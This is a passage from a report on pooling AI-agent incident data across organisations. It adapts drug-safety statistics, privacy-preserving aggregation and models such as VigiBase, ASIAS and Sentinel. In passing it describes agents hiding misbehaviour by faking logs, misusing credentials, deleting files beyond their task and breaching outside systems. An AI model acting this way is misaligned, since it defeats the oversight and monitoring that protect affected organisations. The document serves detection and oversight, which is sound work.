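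Analysts can recalculate each ratio after leaving out the model with the most reports of that behaviour. In the example, this restores model X's PRR to about 3.35. Counting a burst from one faulty tool as a single episode would have prevented most of the problem. But removing one flood of reports may not be enough if there are several. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studied FDA reports of bone death outside the jaw. It included 34 control drugs, such as antihistamines, that have no plausible connection with the condition. The controls' RORs should have been near 1, but the median was 0.16 because a few groups of drugs dominated the reports. Removing those groups raised the other estimates about 2.35-fold, but an increase of that size would bring a ratio of 0.16 only to about 0.38.

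The choice of which reports to leave out can also distort the ratio in the opposite direction. If 19,000 extra reports about slow responses by other models were added to the pool, model X's PRR for credential misuse would double to 6.7. An analyst who is free to choose which reports to drop can therefore get almost any ratio, so the rule for dropping them should be set in advance. *Masking by vaccines in pediatric drug safety signal detection* (Ferrajolo, 2018) proposes a fairly narrow rule for children's medicines, which is to analyse each age group separately and remove vaccine reports if the reaction is one that people typically report after vaccination at that age.

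### Riskier work

Organisations don't assign models to jobs at random. They may give their most capable model the widest permissions and the hardest tasks. That model will then have more reports of serious behaviours against it, even if it is more careful than the others.

Drug safety specialists call the equivalent problem *confounding by indication*. The World Health Organization's database has 167 reports of ischaemic stroke in people taking insulin, compared with 114 expected. But people take insulin because they have diabetes, which raises the risk of stroke. Among reports that give diabetes as the reason for treatment, 81 are of ischaemic stroke, compared with 166 expected, so the excess disappears. Similarly, Model X's PRR fell from 3.35 to 0.90 when the model was compared with other coding agents.

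Confounding can also hide a problem. Finasteride, a drug mostly for men, showed no clear excess of breast cancer reports overall, with 59 received and 47 expected. Few men get breast cancer, however, and among men alone there were 47 reports with 1 expected. Now imagine a model that organisations use mainly for reading documents:

| | Careful-work model | All other models | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
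| All reports: wrong deletions | 10 of 1,000 | 300 of 19,000 | 0.63 |
| Agents that can only read | 0 of 900 | 0 of 9,000 | – |
| Agents that can change files | 10 of 100 | 300 of 10,000 | 3.3 |

The model seems safer than average until it gets permission to change files. An organisation that relied on the overall figure might assign it to work that involves changing files, which is the work it does worst.

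Analysing reports separately by permission or type of work solves this if the reports include those details, which they often don't. Fusaroli and colleagues still found slightly more strokes than expected with insulin among reports that didn't mention diabetes, probably because many of those patients had unrecorded diabetes. A narrower comparison can also make masking worse. The full database had 70 reports of anaemia after tisagenlecleucel, a leukaemia treatment, when 23 were expected. Among leukaemia patients alone, there were 33 reports when 36 were expected, but a third of the reports in that comparison were about three other drugs associated with anaemia.

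Restricting the analysis to serious incidents is especially risky. Suppose a model with access to production systems has 1,000 reports, of which 100 concern credential misuse, while other models have 50 per 1,000. The PRR is 2. Analysts then keep only serious incidents and count every case of credential misuse as serious. Of the remaining reports, half are serious for the model with production access, because small mistakes there do real damage, but only a tenth are serious for the others. Credential misuse now makes up 100 of 550 reports for that model and 50 of every 145 for the others, so the PRR falls to 0.53.

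*Collider bias* arises when analysts select reports by something that both the model's use and the behaviour influence. The cancer drug pembrolizumab, for example, can damage the heart, and the World Health Organization's database has 359 reports of heart failure with it, well above the 152 expected. Among serious reports alone, there are 261, which is fewer than the 291 expected. A pool that collected only incidents with actual harm would build the same bias into its data before any analysis began.

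### What monitors catch and miss

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found in Microsoft data that people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of failures in generative AI cloud services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. False alarms were also more common for generative AI, at 11.0% compared with 3.8%. These figures suggest that monitoring is less mature for AI than for ordinary software. They don't show how often monitors miss an agent's misbehaviour, because most of the generative AI incidents were slow performance or failed deployments, and only 14.5% were invalid results from a model.

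Sidhu and colleagues point out that signs of an incident may be spread across a developer, a cloud provider and the company using the model, so no single organisation sees them all. Some harms are discovered only if the people affected complain.

A member that monitors its agents well will report more incidents and may look worse than one that monitors poorly. If its monitors catch more of every kind of incident on every model, the ratios between models need not change. But monitors usually target particular behaviours, and a developer may run them only on its own model. Suppose model X's developer catches 90% of credential misuse, other developers catch 30%, and all of them catch other faults at the same rate. If the models behave identically, model X will have an ROR of 3. Its ROR in the original example was 3.37, so better monitoring could explain nearly all of that figure.

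The pool could measure detection directly by planting staged incidents in members' systems and counting how many each member reports. It could then fairly compare a member that caught 30% with one that caught 90%. But staged incidents can only resemble behaviours that someone has already imagined, and they may be easier to spot than real ones.

Pooled incident data would be least useful for behaviours that agents conceal, for example by faking their logs as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face intrusion. The hundred hypothetical organisations would together expect ten cases of a one-in-a-million behaviour. If agents hid 99% of those cases, the expected number of visible ones would fall to 0.1, and the chance of seeing any would be 9.5%, the same chance that one organisation would have alone if nothing were hidden.

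A model that is better at hiding its misbehaviour will also look safer in the statistics. If two otherwise identical models misuse credentials, and model A conceals 90% of its misuse while model B conceals half, model A's ROR against model B is 0.2. Auditors could read a random sample of complete sessions instead of waiting for alarms, which would help with common behaviours. But if a behaviour occurs in one session per million, a sample of 10,000 sessions has only a 1% chance of containing a case, and the auditors would still have to recognise it.

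### Reports with a motive

Some people gain by reporting. Tenofovir disoproxil, an HIV drug, is the subject of American lawsuits over bone and kidney injury. In the FDA's database, Qi and colleagues found a reporting odds ratio (ROR) of 157.9 for the drug and bone death outside the jaw. Lawyers had filed 84.5% of the 7,027 reports. The ROR was 6.33 among reports from health professionals, 6.24 in Canada (from only three cases) and 10.5 in Japan. The lawyers' clients may have been ill, but the lawsuits made their cases far more likely to reach the database than other patients' cases.

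A report's label is not a reliable guide to the motive behind it. When Qi and colleagues removed the reports marked as coming from lawyers, 46 of their 47 signals remained. When they instead kept only reports from health professionals, 35 remained. They attribute much of the difference to reports that patients submit at the request of law firms. The stricter filter also discards reports from patients who write in on their own initiative.

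Sometimes the reports resemble one another too closely. The cancer drug docetaxel has 886 reports of anhedonia, an inability to feel pleasure, where 101 would be expected. Fusaroli and colleagues noticed that 95% of them listed the same seven complaints, including hair loss, anxiety and pain, a combination that occurred only six other times in the database. They think these matching reports probably came from a single court case. Removing them leaves 67 reports, fewer than the 97 that would then be expected.

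AI developers would have commercial reasons to influence a pool. Three reports are enough to produce an information component signal if the expected count is below 0.34, so a competitor could create a signal for a little-used model by filing three false reports. Researchers who sell security products have a similar but weaker incentive, and the Agent Incident Registry already depends heavily on what a few of them publish.

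A developer could also protect its own model by filing only true reports. Suppose model X's developer reports 1,000 additional trivial faults. Credential misuse falls from 0.9% of the model's reports to 0.45%, and the PRR falls from 3.35 to 1.68. The expected count rises from 3 to 5.7, so the nine reports of credential misuse no longer count as a signal by the information component either. The extra reports would look like openness, and it would be hard to prove that the developer filed them to hide the signal.

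The pool could accept reports only from known members, require a session identifier and keep the right to inspect the logs. It could also require reports from at least three organisations before it declares a signal. If a behaviour is equally likely at all hundred organisations, this rule would rarely delay a signal, because three cases would come from three different organisations 97% of the time. But if only one or two members give their agents the kind of work that triggers the behaviour, the rule would suppress a real signal indefinitely. Repeated reports from fewer than three organisations should therefore go to a reviewer instead of being dropped.

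### What pooling does to each bias

More data reduces errors that differ at random between organisations, but not errors they share, which it can make more convincing. When people were twice as likely to notice model A's credential misuse, its ROR was 4 although the true value was 2. With 210 reports, the 95% interval ran from 1.9 to 8.5, which included the true value. With a hundred times as many reports and the same bias, it would run from 3.7 to 4.3 and exclude the true value.

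This table ranks the biases from the one pooling helps with most to the one it worsens most. The ranking is a judgement based on how each bias works, since nobody has measured the biases in a pool of agent incidents.

| Bias | Effect of pooling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Even under-reporting | Reduces the damage | The same share of incidents goes missing, but more reports arrive and the estimates become more precise |
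| Gaps in one member's monitoring | Reduces | Other members using the same models may catch what it misses |
| Publicity and early peaks | Leaves alone | Members see the same news and adopt new models at about the same time |
| Behaviour that hides itself | Leaves alone | If no member can see a case, there is nothing to add up |
| Masking | Worsens, but analysts can often correct it | One member's flood of reports raises the expected count for everyone |
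| Confounding by use | Worsens, and is harder to correct | The pool mixes organisations that give different models different work |
| Strategic reporting | Worsens most | A company gains nothing by falsifying its private records, but could gain by misleading a pool |

Calculating expected counts separately for each organisation would limit both masking and confounding. Confounding is the more serious of the two because reports often omit the details needed to correct for it, such as the agent's permissions, while the flood of reports that causes masking is easy to see. Strategic reporting is the most serious of the three because the people doing it can read the pool's rules and change what they send.

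## Combining organisations' data while the records stay with their owners

After the intrusion at Hugging Face, the company had the traces on its own servers but needed OpenAI to tell it whose agent had left them. Other incidents also leave evidence with several organisations. A model's developer usually has the prompts and replies that pass through its service, but no record of what happened afterwards on the customer's machines. The company that deploys the agent has the session logs, the permissions and the complaints from staff. A cloud provider can tell which machines ran and what they connected to, but often not what anyone had asked the agent to do. If the model is downloadable, its developer may have no record of the incident.

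These organisations have good reasons not to hand their logs to one another. The logs contain customers' files, passwords and business plans, and may contain evidence for a lawsuit. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, warns that people who sue a company may be able to demand its written record of AI harms through legal discovery. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database hoping that companies and governments would collect their own incident data and share it. He writes that after eight years, this has not happened in the way he hoped.

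An organisation that truly owns its records keeps the logs on its own systems, can refuse to answer questions about them, and can leave the pool without leaving copies behind. A court can still order the organisation to produce the logs, wherever they are stored, but a plaintiff could not get them from the pool, because the pool would not have them.

### Counts are enough for a signal

Calculating the information component requires only the observed and expected counts for each pair of model and behaviour. Suppose five organisations each have 200 incident reports. In each organisation, 10 reports concern model Z, 2 concern an agent overwriting a backup, and 1 concerns both. Each organisation's expected count for the pair is 10 × 2 / 200 = 0.1, and its observed count is 1.

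| Organisations that share | Observed | Expected | IC025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0.1 | −2.5 |
| Two | 2 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Three | 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Five | 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

A signal requires an IC025 above 0. No organisation comes close with its own data, but three together just reach the threshold and five are well above it. They can combine their data this way without showing anyone their logs. For 50 models and 200 behaviours, each organisation would send 20,000 numbers, which fit in an ordinary spreadsheet.

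When members share only counts, the pool's analysts can't read the details of a case, notice that two members have reported the same one, or regroup the reports later. If they want to compare agents that can only read files with agents that can change them, members have to count the two groups separately from the start. And if one member files overwritten backups under "lost data" while the others have a separate term for them, nobody outside that member will know. A shared dictionary therefore matters even more here than in a database of full reports, where a curator can correct the coding.

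### Why each organisation needs its own expected count

It would be simpler for members to send their raw totals and let the pool calculate one expected count from the sum. This can create a signal out of nothing, as in another invented example:

| | Model X: events / reports | Other models: events / reports | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation A | 80 of 800 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 1 |
| Organisation B | 2 of 200 (1%) | 8 of 800 (1%) | 1 |
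| Merged | 82 of 1,000 (8.2%) | 28 of 1,000 (2.8%) | 2.9 |

Within each organisation, these events are as common with model X as with the other models. But they are ten times as common in A's work as in B's, whichever model does it, and A mostly uses model X. Merging the tables therefore makes model X appear to have a higher rate than the other models, when the difference is actually between the organisations. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

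*Stratification* solves this by calculating the expected count separately within each organisation and then adding the results. A's expected count for model X is 100 × 800 / 1,000 = 80, and B's is 10 × 200 / 1,000 = 2. The total is 82, which equals the observed count, so the IC is 0. The merged table would give an expected count of 110 × 1,000 / 2,000 = 55 and an IC025 of 0.2, which is a false signal. The stratified calculation is more accurate, and it also reveals less because members can do it on their own machines.

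Under stratification, organisations that use only one model can never contribute to an excess, because all of their reports concern that model and their expected count always equals their observed count. Including them can even hide an excess in the pool. If one of the five organisations in the first example used only model Z and had one overwritten backup, its expected count would rise from 0.1 to 1. The pool's expected count would then rise from 0.5 to 1.4, and the IC025 would drop from 0.9 to almost 0.

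A pool could group single-model organisations that do similar work, such as small software companies, and calculate one expected count per group. This brings back some of the risk of Simpson's paradox, because no two companies do quite the same work, but it seems a reasonable compromise for small members. Large members will usually have enough models to serve as their own comparison.

### VigiBase: contributors send copies but keep rights

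Medicine and aviation have pooled incident data for decades, under different arrangements for who holds the records. VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of drug reactions, has the most traditional design. National centres send copies of their reports to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre at least every quarter, and in return can search the whole database.

The countries keep some control over how their data is shared. The complete data on a case may leave the programme only if the country that supplied it gives explicit permission for that case, according to Lindquist's *VigiBase, the WHO Global ICSR Database System* (2008). Outside researchers can buy a search, but they do not get narratives, medical histories or laboratory tests, according to Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *VigiBase Custom Searches*. They get regions instead of countries and age groups instead of ages, partly because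 of agreements among the members. Anyone who uses the data must also accept conditions that ban attempts to identify patients or profile doctors.

A large contributor can negotiate further terms. EU law requires the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to make its reports available to the WHO, but the two sides agreed the conditions in an exchange of letters. According to EMA's *Transfer of data on suspected adverse reactions to WHO*, the terms were updated in 2020 to fit European data protection law, and two later reviews left them unchanged.

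This has worked well enough to attract most countries. The database held 3.8 million reports in March 2007 and, according to *VigiBase* (2026), over 40 million from more than 160 countries at the end of 2024. Lindquist cites a test in which nearly half of the drug–reaction pairs that the IC picked out during a seven-year period later appeared in the medical literature. However, the centre depends on what members choose to send. Lindquist writes that the programme relies largely on their goodwill, and that few reports have even the key fields filled in.

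For AI companies, the harder problem would be that other members keep copies of the reports they receive. A company that left such a pool could stop sending new reports, but the other members would already have read the old ones. SAFE's proposed confidential channel would have the same drawback.

### ASIAS: a third party holds the data

American airlines compete with one another and fear bad publicity, so their position is closer to that of AI companies. In 2007 they and the FAA set up Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, or ASIAS. Airlines submit pilots' safety reports and flight-recorder data to MITRE, a non-profit research organisation with no commercial interest in the results. MITRE removes identifying details, combines the sources and analyses them. ASIAS's *About* promises that each participant still owns what it submitted, that no other participant can access it directly,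 and that nobody will use it to punish anyone.

In return for its data, an airline gets a benchmark that shows its own figures next to an anonymous average, and studies of hazards that affect the whole industry. This is especially useful to small operators, many of which do not generate enough data to understand their own risks, according to the National Business Aviation Association. Participation grew from 7 organisations in 2007 to more than 275 in 2025. ASIAS reports that it has completed over 150 studies, which led airlines to adopt 24 safety measures voluntarily. MITRE later helped set up a similar partnership against healthcare fraud, in which insurers and law enforcement agencies share data through a trusted third party.

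But ASIAS also shows that the people running a pool can have evidence of a danger and still miss it. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing all 67 people on board. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026), who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, described the board's findings on the safety data. An ASIAS review of pilots' reports from February 2020 to October 2024 found 85 describing close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport. A separate automated system recorded an average of 390 occasions a month when the two came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. ASIAS had access to that system's data but did not actively monitor them.

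The people who could have acted often did not know there was a problem. The Army was not a member of ASIAS, and the airline was a member but had no access to the automated proximity data. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that they were setting off collision warnings in airliners' cockpits, and one changed its procedures after finding out. Price (2026) adds in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that estimates of the number of close encounters conflicted and that there was no standard definition of a close encounter.

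An agent pool could fail in the same ways. A company whose agent keeps probing other people's servers may not know, and it won't find out from anonymous statistics. The pool needs a way to alert that member privately, even if it tells nobody else. It also needs someone whose job is to review the data each week. Homendy's board recommended that the FAA set an objective definition of close encounters and publish a database of them, which would let outsiders look for problems that had been missed.

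### Sentinel: the question travels instead of the data

In the FDA's Sentinel system, insurers and healthcare organisations keep their patients' data and convert them into a common format. The FDA investigates questions through *distributed queries*, in which Sentinel's coordinating centre writes a program and sends it to these data partners. Each partner runs the program on its own records and sends back results without patients' identities.

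Sentinel uses insurance claims and other health records instead of voluntary reports, so it can also be used to count the people who took a drug and stayed well. By April 2024 it covered 128.7 million people whose records were still growing, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025). A more recent figure is 138.7 million.

Sentinel's record suggests that distributed queries are better for checking suspected problems than for finding new ones. Between 2022 and 2024, the FDA used Sentinel to evaluate 11 new safety signals that came from other sources. One was a published report of dangerously low blood sugar in a baby taking nadolol, a beta-blocker (a type of heart drug). The FDA used Sentinel to find out how many children took beta-blockers and how often their blood sugar fell dangerously low, and then approved a warning on the labels. When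 the FDA used Sentinel to search for unsuspected side effects of widely used new drugs, two analyses produced statistical alerts, and the agency closed both without a full evaluation.

Even a network of this size often has to wait for enough people to take a drug. The FDA planned Sentinel studies of 12 drugs when it approved them, and for seven it was still monitoring whether there were enough users. Insurance claims also lack much of the clinical detail needed to answer some questions. Agent logs are more detailed, but a pool of them would run into the problem of too little data sooner, because models go out of use so quickly.

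For agents, a distributed query might work like this:

1. The pool's staff write a program that counts, for each model, the sessions in which an agent had permission to delete files and the sessions in which it deleted one outside its task.
2. Each member's engineers read the program and decide whether to run it.
3. The members that agree run it on their own logs, which they have already put into the shared format.
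4. They check that the output contains only counts, and send it.

The right to refuse a query makes this acceptable to members, but it can also bias the answer. If members can see their result before deciding whether to send it, those with embarrassing results will be tempted to refuse. In the backup example, three refusals out of five would remove the signal. Members should therefore have to accept or refuse a query before they run it, and the pool should publish how many refused.

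| | VigiBase | ASIAS | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the records | The contributor, with a copy in Uppsala | The contributor, with a copy at MITRE | Only the contributor |
| What other contributors see | Most of each report | Studies and anonymous benchmarks | Published results |
| Who answers a new question | Any member, by searching | MITRE's analysts | Every partner, by running a program |
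| What happens if a member leaves | Others have already read its reports | Only MITRE has seen its raw data | The partner stops running programs |

ASIAS looks like the best model for a first agent pool, except that the third party should collect counts instead of raw data. It could then find duplicates by phoning members, warn a member privately, and check that the counts make sense. Sentinel-style queries could follow once members had put their logs into a common format.

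### Adding numbers that nobody reveals

Some companies may not trust any third party with their counts. *Secure aggregation* is a cryptographic method that lets them calculate the total without each company telling anyone its own count.

Suppose organisations A, B and C have 2, 0 and 3 cases. Each pair privately agrees on a random number between 0 and 99. A and B choose 37, A and C choose 81, and B and C choose 64. The first organisation named in each pair adds the number to its count, and the second subtracts it. They keep only the last two digits of every result, first adding 100 to any negative result until it is positive.

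| | True count | Calculation | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 + 37 + 81 = 120 | 20 |
| B | 0 | 0 − 37 + 64 = 27 | 27 |
| C | 3 | 3 − 81 − 64 = −142, then −142 + 200 = 58 | 58 |

The coordinator adds 20, 27 and 58 to get 105, and keeps the last two digits, 05, for a total of 5. This is the true total because each random number is added once and subtracted once. The coordinator cannot learn anything about A's count from the 20 that A sent, because any count could have produced 20 with a different random number.

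Real systems use a limit much larger than 100, so that the total can never exceed it. Members can also use expected counts if they first convert them to whole numbers, for example by multiplying by 1,000, so that 0.1 becomes 100. The method takes very little computing even with a hundred members, who would form 4,950 pairs, because each pair can generate all its random numbers from one shared secret.

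Members can use the same method to count how many of them have seen a behaviour at least once. Each enters 1 if it has and 0 if it hasn't, and the total shows whether the cases come from one organisation or many. The pool could then require reports from three organisations before it declares a signal, without learning which ones they were.

The method fails if a member drops out halfway. Without C, the coordinator adds 20 and 27 and gets 47, which is meaningless because C's random numbers have not cancelled. In practical versions, each member splits a backup of its secret among the others, so that a large enough group can reconstruct it and remove the leftover numbers.

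### When a total exposes one member

Secure aggregation hides each member's count, but the total can still reveal it. If A and B share their counts of 2 and 0, they can subtract them from the total of 5 and find that C had 3. With only two members, each can always work out the other's count. A total of zero reveals that every member had none.

Comparing two totals can reveal one member's count even when neither total does so alone. If the pool has 5 cases in March and 9 in April, after a new member adds its past reports, everyone can guess that the extra 4 came from that member. An analyst could do the same on purpose by asking for the total for all members and then the total for all members outside Texas, if only one member is in Texas. The pool should therefore fix its groups in advance and refuse any query that differs from an earlier one by only a few members.

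Some models have only one user, such as a version that a developer has customised for one bank. Any count for that model is a count for that bank.

Secure aggregation can hide which bank or software company saw an agent overwrite its backups, but no method of combining the data can protect the model's developer, because any report of the problem has to name the model. Developers therefore have more to lose from a pool than the companies that use their models.

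### Adding noise

*Differential privacy* deals with some of these leaks by adding random noise to a figure before publication. Adding or removing one record then changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^*ε*, where *ε* (epsilon) is a number that sets the strength of the protection. At *ε* = 1, the factor is about 2.7, so the published figure reveals little about whether a particular report exists. A smaller epsilon gives better protection but needs more noise.

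The noise added to a count usually comes from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and a density proportional to e^(−*ε*|*x*|). Its standard deviation is √2/*ε*, or 1.4 at *ε* = 1. Noise of that size would hardly matter for a count of 5,000, but it would matter more for the counts of around 5 that pooled agent data would be used to find.

The error in the total depends heavily on who adds the noise. If the five organisations in the backup example each add noise to their own counts before sending them, the total's error has a standard deviation of √5 × 1.4 = 3.2. If they first combine the counts using secure aggregation and add noise once to the total, the standard deviation stays at 1.4.

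| | Each of the five adds noise | Noise added once to the secure total |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Chance that a true count of 5 appears as 3 or less | 25% | 7% |
| Chance that a true count of 0 appears as 5 or more | 5.6% | 0.3% |
| False fives among 10,000 pairs with no reports | About 560 | About 34 |

Adding noise separately would lose a quarter of the pool's real signals of this size and create hundreds of false ones. Adding it once would lose far fewer real signals, but an investigator would still need some time to check the 34 false counts of five.

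If one party adds the noise to the total, that party can also subtract it. Members can avoid this by each adding a small share of the noise before they mask their counts. With five members, each share can be the difference between two independent gamma variables of shape 1/5, because five such differences add up to exactly one Laplace variable. No member then knows the total noise, though members who collude can remove their own shares.

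If the pool publishes a running total every month, the same report affects up to twelve figures a year, and the privacy losses add up. To keep the year's total privacy loss at *ε* = 1, each monthly figure could use only a twelfth of it, and the standard deviation of the noise would rise to 17. Publishing only the number of new reports each month avoids this, since each report then affects a single figure.

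Secondly, the usual guarantee protects individual reports but not a member's whole contribution. A member with 80 reports of a behaviour would still raise the published total by about 80. Hiding the whole contribution requires capping it and adding noise in proportion to the cap. With a cap of ten reports per pair, the noise would have a standard deviation of 14, which would obscure the signals the pool was set up to find.

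Differential privacy seems better suited to the figures a pool publishes than to the ones it uses to look for signals. Members could see exact totals under a contract that forbids them to work out one another's counts, and outsiders could see totals with noise added. A contract is a weaker protection than differential privacy, but with counts this small, the noise would make the totals too inaccurate to reveal signals.

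### Why hiding small counts doesn't work

Statistical agencies often use a simpler rule and withhold any count below some minimum, such as three or five. If the five organisations each withheld counts below three, none would report its one case of overwritten backups, and the pooled data would be missing all five cases.

The same happens at a larger scale. The hundred hypothetical organisations from the start would expect ten cases of a one-in-a-million behaviour between them, but nearly every organisation that saw it would see it only once. The chance that any of them would have three or more cases is about 1.5%. A rule that withholds counts below three would leave the pool empty about 98.5% of the time, even though the members would be expected to have seen about ten cases between them.

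A minimum does much less damage if the pool applies it to the total instead. Members add their counts securely, and the coordinator's software releases a total only if it is at least three. This loses very little, because the IC cannot produce a signal from fewer than three reports. But withheld figures can be easy to recover. If a table shows 100 reports for a model and lists 98 of them by behaviour, with one behaviour's count withheld, that count must be 2.

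### Finding duplicates without showing the reports

A developer, its customer and the company whose server the agent attacked may all report the same incident. If three of the five backup cases are reports of one incident, removing the two duplicates lowers the observed count from 5 to 3 and the expected count from 0.5 to about 0.4. The IC025 then falls just below 0, so the backup cases no longer count as a signal.

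Large drug-safety databases overlap a great deal. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) found about 11.1 million reports that appear in both VigiBase and the FDA's database. At the end of 2025, VigiBase held 42.4 million reports and the FDA's database held 26.3 million, so adding the two totals would overcount by nearly a fifth. Investigators find duplicates by comparing individual reports. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, for example, used a copy of VigiBase with about 36 million reports. A pool that collects only counts can't find duplicates this way because it has no reports to compare.

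If each incident has an identifier, members could find duplicates by replacing it with a *hash*, a scrambled code that is always the same for the same input, and looking for equal hashes. This is safe only if the identifier is long and random. If members instead hash the date, target and behaviour, there may be only 73 million combinations in a year (365 dates × 1,000 targets × 200 behaviours), and a computer can hash them all in minutes to find a match.

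*Private set intersection* is safer. It uses a kind of scrambling that two parties can apply in either order with the same result. In this toy version, the operation is to raise a number to a secret power and keep the remainder after dividing by 23:

1. The developer and the victim each have a report whose identifier corresponds to the number 3. The developer's secret power is 3 and the victim's is 5.
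2. The developer calculates 3³ = 27, which leaves a remainder of 4, and sends 4 to the victim. The victim raises 4 to the power of 5 and gets 1,024, which leaves 12.
3. The victim calculates 3⁵ = 243, which leaves 13, and sends 13 to the developer. The developer raises 13 to the power of 3 and gets 2,197, which also leaves 12.
4. They compare results. Both have 12, so the reports match. If the victim's identifier had been 7, the final number would have been 14.

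When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, neither side can work backwards from what it receives, so each learns only which incidents they have in common. The developer and the victim can then agree which of them will count each shared incident.

The method needs an exact match because scrambling turns "July" and "August" into unrelated codes. Two reports that disagree about the month won't match at all, whereas the scoring method used on drug reports would only lower their score. Members could repeat the comparison with different combinations of fields, such as target and behaviour without the date, and have people from the two organisations discuss any match. A counting rule would make much of this unnecessary. Only the organisation that ran the agent would count an incident, and the developer and the victim would have to pass their reports to it. The rule would miss incidents whose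 operator nobody can trace, so the pool should keep a separate list of those.

### What it costs

Most of the work is in preparing the data, whichever arrangement the pool chooses. Sentinel's partners all convert their records into one format, and its coordinating centre reviews the quality of the converted data with them. A federal contract pays for the centre. If converting a company's agent logs took one engineer three months (an invented figure), a pool of a hundred members would need 25 years of engineers' time before it could run its first query.

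Monthly counts take less work, because a member can start by coding only the incidents it already knows about. McGregor notes that many companies collect complaints, bug reports and flaws without calling them incidents, and these would be a sensible place to begin.

### Competition law

Rival developers who pool data also need legal advice, because competition law in both the United States and the EU restricts exchanges of information that could help competitors coordinate, such as current prices, sales volumes and plans. The number of sessions a model ran last month is close to a sales volume, so sharing it may be restricted.

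American antitrust agencies used to offer healthcare providers a safe harbour for exchanging data on prices and costs, which companies in other industries also used as a guide. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and at least five providers had to contribute, with none accounting for more than a quarter of any figure. The agencies withdrew the safe harbour in 2023, so meeting these conditions no longer guarantees protection. The conditions also suit AI agent data poorly, because a model may be obsolete after three months and one developer in a pool of six could easily account for more than a quarter of the sessions.

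Secure totals help here because no competitor sees another's volume. Stratified expected counts also help, because members calculate them from incident reports and don't have to share usage. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act exempts exchanges of cyber threat indicators from American antitrust law, but the exemption has the same limits as the Act's protection from liability.

A member may stop using a model because of what it learned from the pool, but if members agree to stop using it, that could look like a boycott. The pool should therefore publish its evidence and let each member decide alone.

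### False numbers

Privacy makes cheating easier. In the secure aggregation example, C could send a number based on −2 instead of 3. The total would be 0, and the coordinator could not tell that C had cheated. C could also enter 50 to make a competitor's model look dangerous.

A cryptographic method called a *range proof* is a partial remedy. It lets a member show that its hidden number lies between, say, 0 and 20 without revealing the number. This rules out −2 and 50, but C could still enter 0. The number of members that have seen a behaviour is harder to manipulate, because one dishonest member can change it by only one.

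Members could also *commit* to their counts. Each month a member would publish a code calculated from its count and a long random number, which it keeps secret. The code doesn't reveal the count, but it will no longer match if the member changes the count later. An auditor could then pick a few members at random and ask them to reveal their counts and random numbers and show the logs behind them. If auditors check 5 out of 100 members each month, a member that cheats every month has a 46% chance of being audited within a year. That may be enough to deter a company with a reputation to lose, provided the auditor can recognise an incident the company has left out.

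## From a statistical signal to a confirmed behaviour

Even if every member sends honest counts, a signal only shows which model and behaviour to investigate. When drug regulators find a signal, they first check that the reports are correctly coded, are not duplicates and do not describe a known reaction. They then decide how urgent the signal is, judge whether the drug is the likely cause, look for confirmation elsewhere, act, and watch whether the reports fall. Many signals go no further than that first step, including most of those that Evans and colleagues found in Britain.

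### Checking the reports

In the earlier invented example, if two of model X's nine reports of credential misuse were duplicates or miscoded, the remaining seven would not be a signal under the information component.

Such errors are easy to find in real data. The OECD's incident monitor has two entries from 6 August 2026 that appear to describe the same event, in which a Meta model got into another company's system during a test. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) says the model altered that company's systems, while *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says no damage occurred. Anyone who counted both entries would record one harmful incident and one harmless one.

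Next, an analyst has to read the cases. Perhaps in five of model X's nine reports a project file told the agent to use the key, and in the other four the agent went looking for keys after a login failed. Only the second group is worrying. The analyst should then split the other models' credential reports in the same way, because splitting only model X's would make the comparison unfair.

Regulators give priority to reactions that are serious, new, likely to affect many people, or easy to prevent. For agents, how long the model will stay in use also matters. A mild fault can probably wait if the developer will withdraw the model next month, unless the replacement had much the same training.

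### The Naranjo questions

To judge whether a drug caused a particular patient's reaction, assessors often use ten questions that the pharmacologist C. A. Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981. An unknown answer scores 0. The agent versions below are invented.

| Question about the drug | Yes | No | Possible question about an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do earlier conclusive reports describe this reaction? | +1 | 0 | Has anyone confirmed the behaviour in this model? |
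| Did the reaction begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | Did the behaviour begin after the switch to this model? |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped, or took an antidote? | +1 | 0 | Did it end when the organisation withdrew the model? |
| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | Does it recur when investigators rerun the model? |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | Could the tools, the instructions or an attacker explain it? |
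| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | Does a different model do the same in that situation? |
| Did tests find toxic levels of the drug in the body? | +1 | 0 | Do the logs show that this model took the action? |
| Did it vary with the dose? | +1 | 0 | Does it vary with the agent's permissions or reasoning effort? |
| Has the patient reacted to similar drugs before? | +1 | 0 | Has the organisation seen it with related models? |
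| Does objective evidence confirm the reaction? | +1 | 0 | Do the affected system's own records confirm it? |

A total of 9 or more makes the drug a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". Nobody has tested these weights on agents, so the people running a pool could use the questions but should leave out the scores.

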